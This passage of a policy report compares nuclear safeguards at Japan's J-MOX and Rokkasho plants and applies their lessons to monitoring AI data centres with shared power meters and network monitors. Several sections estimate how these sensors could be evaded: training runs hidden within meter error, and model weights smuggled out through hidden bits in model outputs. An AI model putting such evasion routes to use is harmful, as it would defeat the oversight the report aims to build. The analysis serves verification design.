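The factory, known as J-MOX, will turn mixed oxide powder from the reprocessing plant into fuel assemblies for Japanese power reactors. It is designed to handle up to 130 tonnes of uranium and plutonium a year. JNFL began building it in October 2010, stopped after the Fukushima accident and resumed work on the main building in September 2022. By July 2024 the factory was about 17% built, according to Aomori Prefecture. A month later JNFL moved the completion target to fiscal 2027, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants* (2024). Under the January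 2026 plan, as summarized by IPFM, the factory is due to produce its first fuel in fiscal 2030, containing 2 tonnes of plutonium, or 250 significant quantities.

J-MOX is the best available test of whether the IAEA and Japan learned from the reprocessing plant, because they planned from the start to share instruments there. The IAEA set up a project for J-MOX in 2005, five years before construction began. Most public information about its safeguards comes from Chew and colleagues, who are describing their own project.

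The plan includes more than 50 cameras and more than 20 unattended systems for measuring plutonium. Machines will do almost all the work inside the factory. Most of the instruments will run without an inspector present and send their data automatically to a central server. Inspectors will verify the whole inventory once a year and check plutonium in powder and other loose forms more often. Between these checks, shared instruments will track the material continuously from when the powder arrives.

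Two software systems will help inspectors evaluate the data and check stocks and movements remotely. This goes further than the sharing ATOMICA describes at Rokkasho, where the inspectorates share a database but evaluate the data separately. If the IAEA and Japan's inspectors both rely on the same program to identify suspicious movements, an error in the program could make both miss the same one. They could guard against this by checking some of the raw data themselves or by running different programs on it. Chew and colleagues do not explain how separate the two inspectorates' evaluations will be.

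Versions of the systems for measuring fuel assemblies, powder canisters and glove boxes are already in use and proven at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's plutonium fuel factory in Tokai, and engineers have improved the designs based on inspectors' experience there. This is a clear improvement on Rokkasho, where the equipment had not been tried first at a plant of similar size.

Plutonium stuck inside glove boxes at the Tokai factory led to the long dispute between the operator and the IAEA. At J-MOX, inspectors will depend on JNFL's detectors to measure this kind of residue, and in 2024 the IAEA had still not settled how to protect the detectors' signals. It wanted to reduce the cost of sharing the system while keeping control over how the detectors are authenticated.

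### Who settles the requirements

The Joint Technical Committee, formed in early 2006, has to approve shared equipment and software at each stage. The IAEA, the Japan Safeguards Office, the NMCC and JNFL belong to it. A second group with the same members handles inspection procedures and checks of the building against its design. Both groups meet twice a year, mostly at Rokkasho, and keep minutes and a list of actions that everyone can see.

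Meeting twice a year proved too infrequent once construction resumed, so in 2023 the IAEA, the Japan Safeguards Office and JNFL began holding video meetings every two weeks. At the IAEA's request, JNFL uses three-dimensional models of the factory to show IAEA staff rooms that have not been built yet, so the parties can agree where to put detectors before the concrete is poured. At the Rokkasho reprocessing plant, the IAEA could not state its needs early enough to do this.

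These arrangements also give JNFL a formal part in approving software that will check JNFL's declarations. The company had a similar role at Rokkasho, where it helped write review software. An operator can point out practical problems that others would miss, but it will also know the system's limits very well. The IAEA still makes some decisions alone. Its committees review the overall safeguards approach for J-MOX, which determines what inspectors must verify. The agency then negotiates the detailed procedures with the Japan Safeguards Office and the NMCC.

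Since January 2024, a Japanese expert who had worked on J-MOX at JNFL has been helping the IAEA's team at no cost to the agency. Chew and colleagues describe this person as a bridge between people with different languages and working cultures, who can explain a drawing before a misunderstanding becomes expensive. The IAEA understandably finds this useful, but the arrangement also leaves it relying on a former member of the operator's project to interpret the operator's documents.

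### Delays and conflicts with safety work

J-MOX has been delayed even though work on its safeguards started early. The IAEA drafted a safeguards approach for the plant in 2006 and was revising it in 2024 because its objectives for Japan as a whole had changed. The parties specified authentication too late at the reprocessing plant but started so early at J-MOX that some of the work had to be redone.

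Some equipment had also left the manufacturers before there was anywhere to install it. JNFL has to store it in conditions that keep it from deteriorating. Cameras are less of a problem, because the IAEA can send them to other plants and buy more later, but a detector built for one glove box has no other use. The IAEA's equipment may also spend years on the premises of the company it is meant to monitor, so inspectors need to seal it long before it produces any data.

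The delay was mainly due to the stricter safety rules Japan introduced after Fukushima. JNFL had to wait for approval under them before continuing with the main building. No one may install equipment in the factory, including the IAEA's, until the Nuclear Regulation Authority has completed the relevant safety reviews. The Authority also contains the Japan Safeguards Office, which is helping to develop the same equipment, so one part of the organisation can delay another's work. The rule is reasonable because safeguards equipment can be as dangerous in an earthquake as any other equipment, but it gives the IAEA little control over its own timetable.

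Safety work can also change the design that safeguards engineers have been working from. A fire barrier added across a room might block a camera's view, and a wall thickened to withstand earthquakes might mean moving a detector and running its cable along a longer route. The IAEA would then have to reconsider which surfaces to seal, and might need to repeat part of its security review. If the safety engineers and the safeguards team have not shown each other their plans, nobody may notice the problem until the wall is in place. Chew and colleagues do not describe such a case. Their fortnightly meetings and virtual tours should make one less likely, provided that JNFL's safety engineers keep the models up to date.

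The same risk exists at the reprocessing plant, where the instruments are already in place. JNFL is still adding protection against tornadoes, fires, floods and severe accidents, and has to connect new equipment to old. Each change near a sealed cable or cabinet may give inspectors more to check. In its slides for the September 2026 review meeting, JNFL says that the plant differs from power reactors and has no earlier case to follow, so the company is preparing extra documents to justify its design.

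### How the two plants compare

The table compares the plants on four points that caused difficulty at Rokkasho.

| | Rokkasho | J-MOX |
|---|---|---|
| When the parties specified authentication | For most systems, after the original design | During design, but still unresolved for the glove box system in 2024 |
| Who owns the instruments | The IAEA owns the gauges on 12 vessels, and JNFL owns those on 80 others and the sampling network | The IAEA, the Japan Safeguards Office and JNFL each own some |
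| Who maintains them | The IAEA maintains the electronics of its own gauges, and JNFL planned to replace the glove box hubs | Each owner maintains its own, with the IAEA involved throughout |
| How data is released | The general rule is that the operator declares first, but JNFL sees readings from its own sensors immediately | No published rules |

The clearest improvement is in authentication. The IAEA's 2006 policy on joint use came too late for Rokkasho's designers, but the new factory's designers could follow it almost from the beginning. The glove box system is still unfinished despite this early requirement, but solving the problem during design should be much cheaper than solving it in a finished building.

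The parties have again divided ownership of the equipment among themselves, although Ehinger and Johnson suggested in 2009 that it might have been more practical for the IAEA to own it. The IAEA now takes part in designing and maintaining instruments it does not own, and the parties now use standard components and data collection software. These changes should make repairs easier and lower the cost of connecting the systems, but a single flaw in a standard component could affect many instruments at once.

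The most serious gap is that the rules on releasing data can't be compared. J-MOX will send readings to a central server automatically, so several parties could have them within moments. The parties may well have agreed to withhold the readings until JNFL has made its declaration, but they have not published such a rule.

The two plants cannot yet be compared on cost, the accuracy of the shared instruments or the time inspectors spend on them, because J-MOX has never handled plutonium and Rokkasho has never worked at commercial scale. Even once both plants are operating, J-MOX could be easier to monitor for reasons unrelated to how the parties share equipment, because a fuel factory handles powder, pellets and finished assemblies, while much of a reprocessing plant is full of liquid behind thick walls. J-MOX also depends on powder from Rokkasho, so another long delay there could leave the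 new instruments unused.

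## What Rokkasho implies for AI data centre sensors shared by national and international inspectors

As of December 2026, no international body appears to have the authority to put sensors in data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run AI systems. But some people are calling for international oversight. In July, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds such tools. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would monitor AI chips, but it acknowledges that the political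 will for this does not yet exist.

Governments currently ask for much less. The European Commission has proposed that data centres disclose how efficiently they use energy and water (DCD, *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers*), but this would not give inspectors a meter.

According to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 1 December 2026), the technology is also not ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Operators could turn the data centres back on if the sensors worked. Amodo is building a pilot system with network monitors on one rack of chips. The startup Lucid Computing is testing other methods on its own racks. A government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat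 the methods and publishes the failures. At Rokkasho, the lack of early, valid security tests led to expensive changes.

### Who would own the sensors and see the data

In writing on AI verification, the prover runs the computers and the verifier checks them. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya plans for a prover made up of a government and all its companies working together. The IAEA makes the same assumption when it reviews equipment for Rokkasho. This assumption leaves no obvious place for a national regulator that is checking the same company.

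*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes the closest match to Japan's arrangement. National governments would collect usage reports from companies and audit their data centres, and an International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor the national systems.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include both monitoring features inside the chips and devices outside them. The comparison covers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are the ones we can learn most about from Rokkasho.

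There are detailed plans for network monitors. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, want both sides to vet any device that intercepts data between chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a monitor for the cables between a data centre and the outside world that doesn't require either side to trust the other's electronics. It works in four steps:

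1. The monitor calculates a hash of the passing data. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can work backwards from it to the data.
2. It sends the verifier only the hashes. A passive splitter, a piece of glass that divides light between fibres, gives the company a copy, so the company can check that nothing else is leaving.
3. The company stores the original data.
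4. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The company has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check it without showing it to the verifier.

They have simulated part of this in software, but the design still needs testing in practice. In the larger system Cankaya describes, the verifier installs the monitors in the company's building, and each side relies only on chips made and assembled in its own country. This arrangement resembles the IAEA's ownership of the gauges on Rokkasho's 12 most important vessels, except that the company can see everything the verifier receives.

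Power meters would serve a similar purpose to Rokkasho's material balance. Baker and colleagues suggest using them to estimate a data centre's total computing, then comparing it with what the company's declared jobs would need. They list calculating how much power a given job should draw as an unsolved problem. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect it to be difficult to tell from power use what chips are doing if a state is trying to disguise it.

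Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verification for International AI Governance* that such data streams can introduce vulnerabilities. Cankaya also wants the verifier to install sensors that detect radio signals and sound, since either could carry data out without a cable. These sensors would send the verifier only an alarm.

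Chips can also provide data about themselves, and the manufacturer already has a role in this. Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, plans to verify the location of chips at some cloud companies outside the United States, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia has not given a start date. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, which could show that a chip is in the wrong country but not which building it is in.

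Such reports depend on a secret key inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Harack and colleagues add that nobody knows how to prove that an advanced chip is free of hidden changes without destroying it. The alternative is to watch the chip being made, which could expose some of the industry's most valuable secrets. They therefore think rival states are more likely to agree on devices outside the chip.

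### One data centre with two inspectorates

Suppose a company has a data centre with 50,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A national regulator enforces domestic rules there, and an international body must reach its own conclusion about the country. The company declares what each job did and how many chips it used. A power meter measures the supply to the chips, and a network monitor of the kind Cankaya and colleagues designed watches traffic at the boundary. The arrangement below is an inference from the experience at Rokkasho, not a proposal by Cankaya and colleagues.

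The international body should own both sensors and give the regulator the data, as the IAEA does with its 12 gauges. If the regulator owned them, the body would have to authenticate equipment belonging to the state it was checking. The body could also copy the readings from the company's power meters, but only as a supplementary check.

The body's meter could be a ring that clamps around the supply cable, so it shares no electronics with the company's meter. It should digitally sign its readings at the clamp, so nobody has to seal a long data cable. Inspectors would have to look for generators or other supplies that bypass the clamp, just as the IAEA has to know about all the pipes leading out of a tank.

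On the network, the best place to split the signal is in the optical fibre, where one splitter could feed both the international body's monitor and the regulator's. Two pressure gauges that share a tube always give slightly different readings, and inspectors have to decide whether the difference matters. But two devices that hash the same data in the same way must give identical results, so any mismatch means something is wrong, though it doesn't show which device is at fault.

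Splitting the light weakens it. If three branches share it equally, each gets a third. Cankaya says it is still unclear whether passive splitters would work well enough on the fastest links, which connect the chips to each other and to storage.

Each device should create its own private key and never release it. The company and both inspectorates would have the public keys, so neither inspectorate could forge the other's readings.

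Repairs would be a bigger nuisance than at Rokkasho, because people work in a data centre every day. Cankaya and colleagues use a failure rate of one unexpected hardware fault per 50,000 chip-hours, taken from a training run by Meta. At that rate, the company would have

50,000 chips × 24 hours ÷ 50,000 = 24 faults a day.

The body should seal only the cabinets that hold its own sensors and rely on cameras and the network boundary for the rest, because sealing every server and calling an inspector each time a seal had to be broken would be unworkable. If a sensor failed, a second monitor on each link would keep the data coming until an inspector arrived. Staff could then replace the sensor with a sealed spare while the inspector watched, and the body could examine the old one in a laboratory.

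Updates are easier if there is little to update. Cankaya would keep the network monitor's logic fixed and very simple, and put the complicated, changeable software in the secure facility that checks the samples. The computers there could run only programs that both the prover and the verifier had signed. The regulator should have to sign too if it relies on the results.

As at Rokkasho, the company should have to declare its computing before it sees the power meter's readings, so that it cannot exploit the meter's errors. The sealed meter could store each hour's readings until the company had made its declaration for that hour, then release them to both inspectorates at the same time. The company could still inspect the readings as they left the building.

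The order matters less for the network monitor. Hashes either match or they don't, so the company has no measurement error to exploit and can see them immediately. But the company must not know in advance which hashes the inspectors will choose.

### What the two sensors could miss

Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt each, so this data centre would draw about 50 megawatts at full load. A meter with an error of 1% could overlook the power used by 500 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. If the hidden chips achieved 40% of that, in a year they would do

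500 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The meter's error could therefore hide a run six times that size, which is more computation than they estimate was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In practice the meter-based estimate would probably be even less certain, because power use depends on the job as well as the number of chips. Similarly, an illustrative 1% error at Rokkasho amounts to ten significant quantities of plutonium a year.

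The network monitor has the opposite weakness. It says little about what happens inside the data centre, but makes it harder to get the results out. Cankaya and colleagues calculate the chance that random checks will find at least one false record as

1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number of checks).

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, however many records there are. But if only one record in 100,000 is false, the chance falls to 3%. A secret training run might need very few false records, since most of its data would never cross the boundary.

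The company could also hide information in genuine answers to customers. AI models generate words partly at random, and small differences between computers make it impossible to check every word exactly. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would allow about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token (a word or part of one). If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, they could carry 40 million hidden bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. With 50,000 chips, it would take about nine days. This is a worst case in which the company controls all the outputs, and methods that make the outputs exactly reproducible could remove most of the capacity for hidden data.

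The power meter and the network monitor are therefore more useful together. A company that wanted to train a model in secret would have to keep the extra power use within the meter's margin of error, and then either get the model past the network monitor or use it only inside the building.

### Sharing or separate instruments

Saving money is a weaker reason to share these sensors than it was at Rokkasho. Cankaya wants verification equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so 50,000 of them would cost about $1.6 billion. Even the 1% target would then allow $16 million for sensors, which might be enough for two sets of electronics.

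The best argument for sharing sensors is that it lowers the risk of secrets being stolen. The network monitor may have to sit where the company's traffic is unencrypted. Each additional device there gives thieves another way to steal customers' messages or a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. One device is also easier for the company's engineers to examine than two.

Sharing could also make consent easier to get. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that one set of verification tools could show that a company complies with corporate standards, domestic law and international agreements, which would lower the company's costs. A government might be more willing to admit an international sensor if the sensor gave its own regulator useful data, as the IAEA's gauges do for Japan's inspectors.

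The first argument for separate instruments is that a national regulator has to guard against a company, while the international body has to guard against a company backed by a state. Harack thinks that confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that hides data from the machine's owner while the chip processes it, is probably good enough to start with for commercial models. OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of technology, with each party keeping its data private from the others. But Harack would not rely on current versions to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

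Within a year or two, a regulator could therefore install cheap sensors that satisfy domestic law, but an international body might later find that it could not trust them. The parties would then have to add seals, new electronics and security tests to equipment already in use. Such late changes made Rokkasho's shared instruments so expensive that Ehinger and Johnson thought it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own them.

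Separate instruments avoid this problem and make it clearer that each inspectorate has reached its own conclusion. They also protect against a shared design flaw, provided that the two devices are different. If both inspectorates bought the same monitor from the same supplier, they would pay twice and could still make the same mistake.

The best arrangement is probably for both inspectorates to share what is hard to duplicate, such as the fibre, power cable and sealed cabinet, and for each to have its own hash device, keys and analysts, which are cheap by comparison. A regulator that acts before any treaty exists could prepare for this at little cost by leaving spare splitter outputs, cabinet space and protected cable routes, much as JNFL set aside space for inspectors at Rokkasho.

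National and international inspectors would have to choose whether to share machines in the facility that checks the samples, as they do in Rokkasho's laboratory, or use separate ones. Cankaya would put at least three small groups of computers inside the company's data centre, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All would receive the same data, and no result could leave unless the groups' outputs matched. A regulator that did not trust the company would probably need a fourth group.

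Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Using it would resemble sending samples from Rokkasho to the IAEA's laboratory in Austria. The host would no longer control the checking, but the company's secrets would have to be sent there, which Cankaya wants to avoid even if they are encrypted.

### Incidents and live data

A national regulator might need to know within minutes that someone is stealing a model or that an AI system is attacking other computers, so it could not wait for an hourly declaration.

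Shorter intervals would help. A data centre's records are already digital, so software could send the inspectors a hash of the company's job log every minute. The company could not change the log afterwards without the inspectors noticing, but would not have to reveal it yet. JNFL can't commit itself to its plutonium figures as quickly, because some of them depend on laboratory samples.

The parties would still have to agree on the interval. Harack and colleagues note that verifiers generally prefer short delays to limit how long anyone can break the rules, while provers may prefer long ones to protect sensitive information. They add that both sides might choose faster checks to make an agreement more stable.

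However, the network monitor would be of little use in an emergency even if the regulator received its output immediately, because a hash does not show what the data means. The regulator would need a separate live feed from the company's own security systems. The international body should treat that feed as the company's evidence and not base its conclusion on it.

The power meter is a harder case, because a sudden change in power could help the regulator understand an incident. The meter could have an emergency setting that sent live readings to the regulator and immediately alerted the international body. The body would then give readings from that period less weight and check more of the period's hashes. A state could declare false emergencies to see readings early, so the agreement should limit how often it may declare one. Cankaya suggests a similar limit on equipment faults, because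 a dishonest verifier could deliberately cause faults to send itself information one bit at a time.

### Computing has no significant quantity

Eight kilograms of plutonium is as dangerous now as it was in 1977. The IAEA can therefore use the same figure for decades to decide how accurate its instruments should be.

There is no such figure for computing. Belfield reported in 2024 that 10²⁶ operations had emerged as the level at which governments gave a training run extra scrutiny. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor any above 10²². They say they chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls the amount of computing an indirect measure of risk and recommends that experts revise the limits regularly.

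The limits would have to fall because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to their limit of 10²⁴ operations. It shows how many H100s, running for a year at 40% of full speed, would reach the limit, and how accurate the power meter would have to be to detect them among 50,000.

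| Time since the limit was set | Equivalent limit (operations) | H100s needed for a year | Share of the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁴ | 79 | 0.16% |
| After 2 years | 1.1 × 10²³ | 9 | 0.02% |
| After 5 years | 4 × 10²¹ | less than 1 | 0.0007% |

No power meter could detect a single chip in a data centre of this size. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would also restrict AI research, partly to slow this trend. Without such restrictions, inspectors would have to rely more and more on checking what the chips are doing, and less on measuring how much they do.

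A falling limit also makes undeclared sites more important. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts but might miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large facilities, found ones holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Sensors in declared data centres can't detect a secret one. The IAEA has the same problem with secret nuclear plants, but in Japan it started with a state that had agreed to declare all its nuclear material.

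### Secrets and rapid changes

The IAEA keeps some information from its hosts, such as news that a seal has failed. AI companies are likely to demand to see everything a foreign device sends out, since they would otherwise have to trust that it was not leaking their models. The design by Cankaya and colleagues lets the company read everything that leaves the network monitor. An international body probably cannot keep information from companies as the IAEA does and still get their consent.

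The body inspecting AI data centres may not need as much secrecy as inspectors at Rokkasho, because it can choose which records to check after the company has committed to their hashes. Even a company that knew every detail of the monitor would not know which hashes the body would pick. But the company would know when the monitor had broken down, so the agreement would have to treat a missing hash as seriously as a wrong one.

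A competitor or a foreign intelligence service might be able to tell from second-by-second power readings when a company had started a major training run. Hourly averages reveal less but are also less useful for working out what the chips are doing. Inspectors face a milder version of this conflict between confidentiality and verification over Rokkasho's process data.

Equipment in a data centre would also change much faster than at Rokkasho, because AI companies often replace chips and software. A new generation of chips may do several times as much work with the same power, so inspectors would have to recalibrate their estimates with every delivery. Harack and colleagues expect a new feature inside AI chips to take at least a few years to prepare and introduce. Cankaya wants monitoring equipment that the parties can install within weeks or months, which favours simple devices on cables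 and power lines. Even these devices would need a new security review if the company rearranged its network around them.

### When the host is a great power

Japan had accepted inspection of all its nuclear material long before Rokkasho existed. The United States and China, the governments that matter most for AI, have accepted nothing comparable. Most of the leading AI companies are based in these two countries, and both governments see them as sources of economic and military strength.

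Japan's inspectors could help the IAEA because they had an interest in catching a dishonest operator. But an American or Chinese AI regulator might be equally strict about safety at home and still want to protect a national company from foreign inspectors. The international body would therefore have to assume that the regulator could pass on whatever it learned from a shared sensor.

Outsiders would also have less leverage. Belfield proposes that only states with certified regulation should be able to import advanced chips. That could persuade many countries to accept sensors, but it would put little pressure on a country whose own companies design the chips. A great power could also leave the agreement and keep any equipment on its territory.

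False alarms would also be more dangerous, because rivals racing to build more powerful AI might not be as patient as the IAEA, which could spend years discussing stuck plutonium with the operator of a Japanese fuel factory. Cankaya warns that a mismatch might come from an attempt to cheat, a fault in the software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as cheating, but accepting every excuse would remove the fear of getting caught. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch and how much the company would have to disclose at each stage.

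Unlike Japan and the IAEA, the United States and China would each be both prover and verifier, so they would have something to offer each other. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty puts both on its governing council and supports each country's efforts to check the other. Each might therefore insist on its own monitor in the other's data centres, with its own chips and keys. An international body could supply a third monitor on the same fibre for countries that cannot check for themselves.
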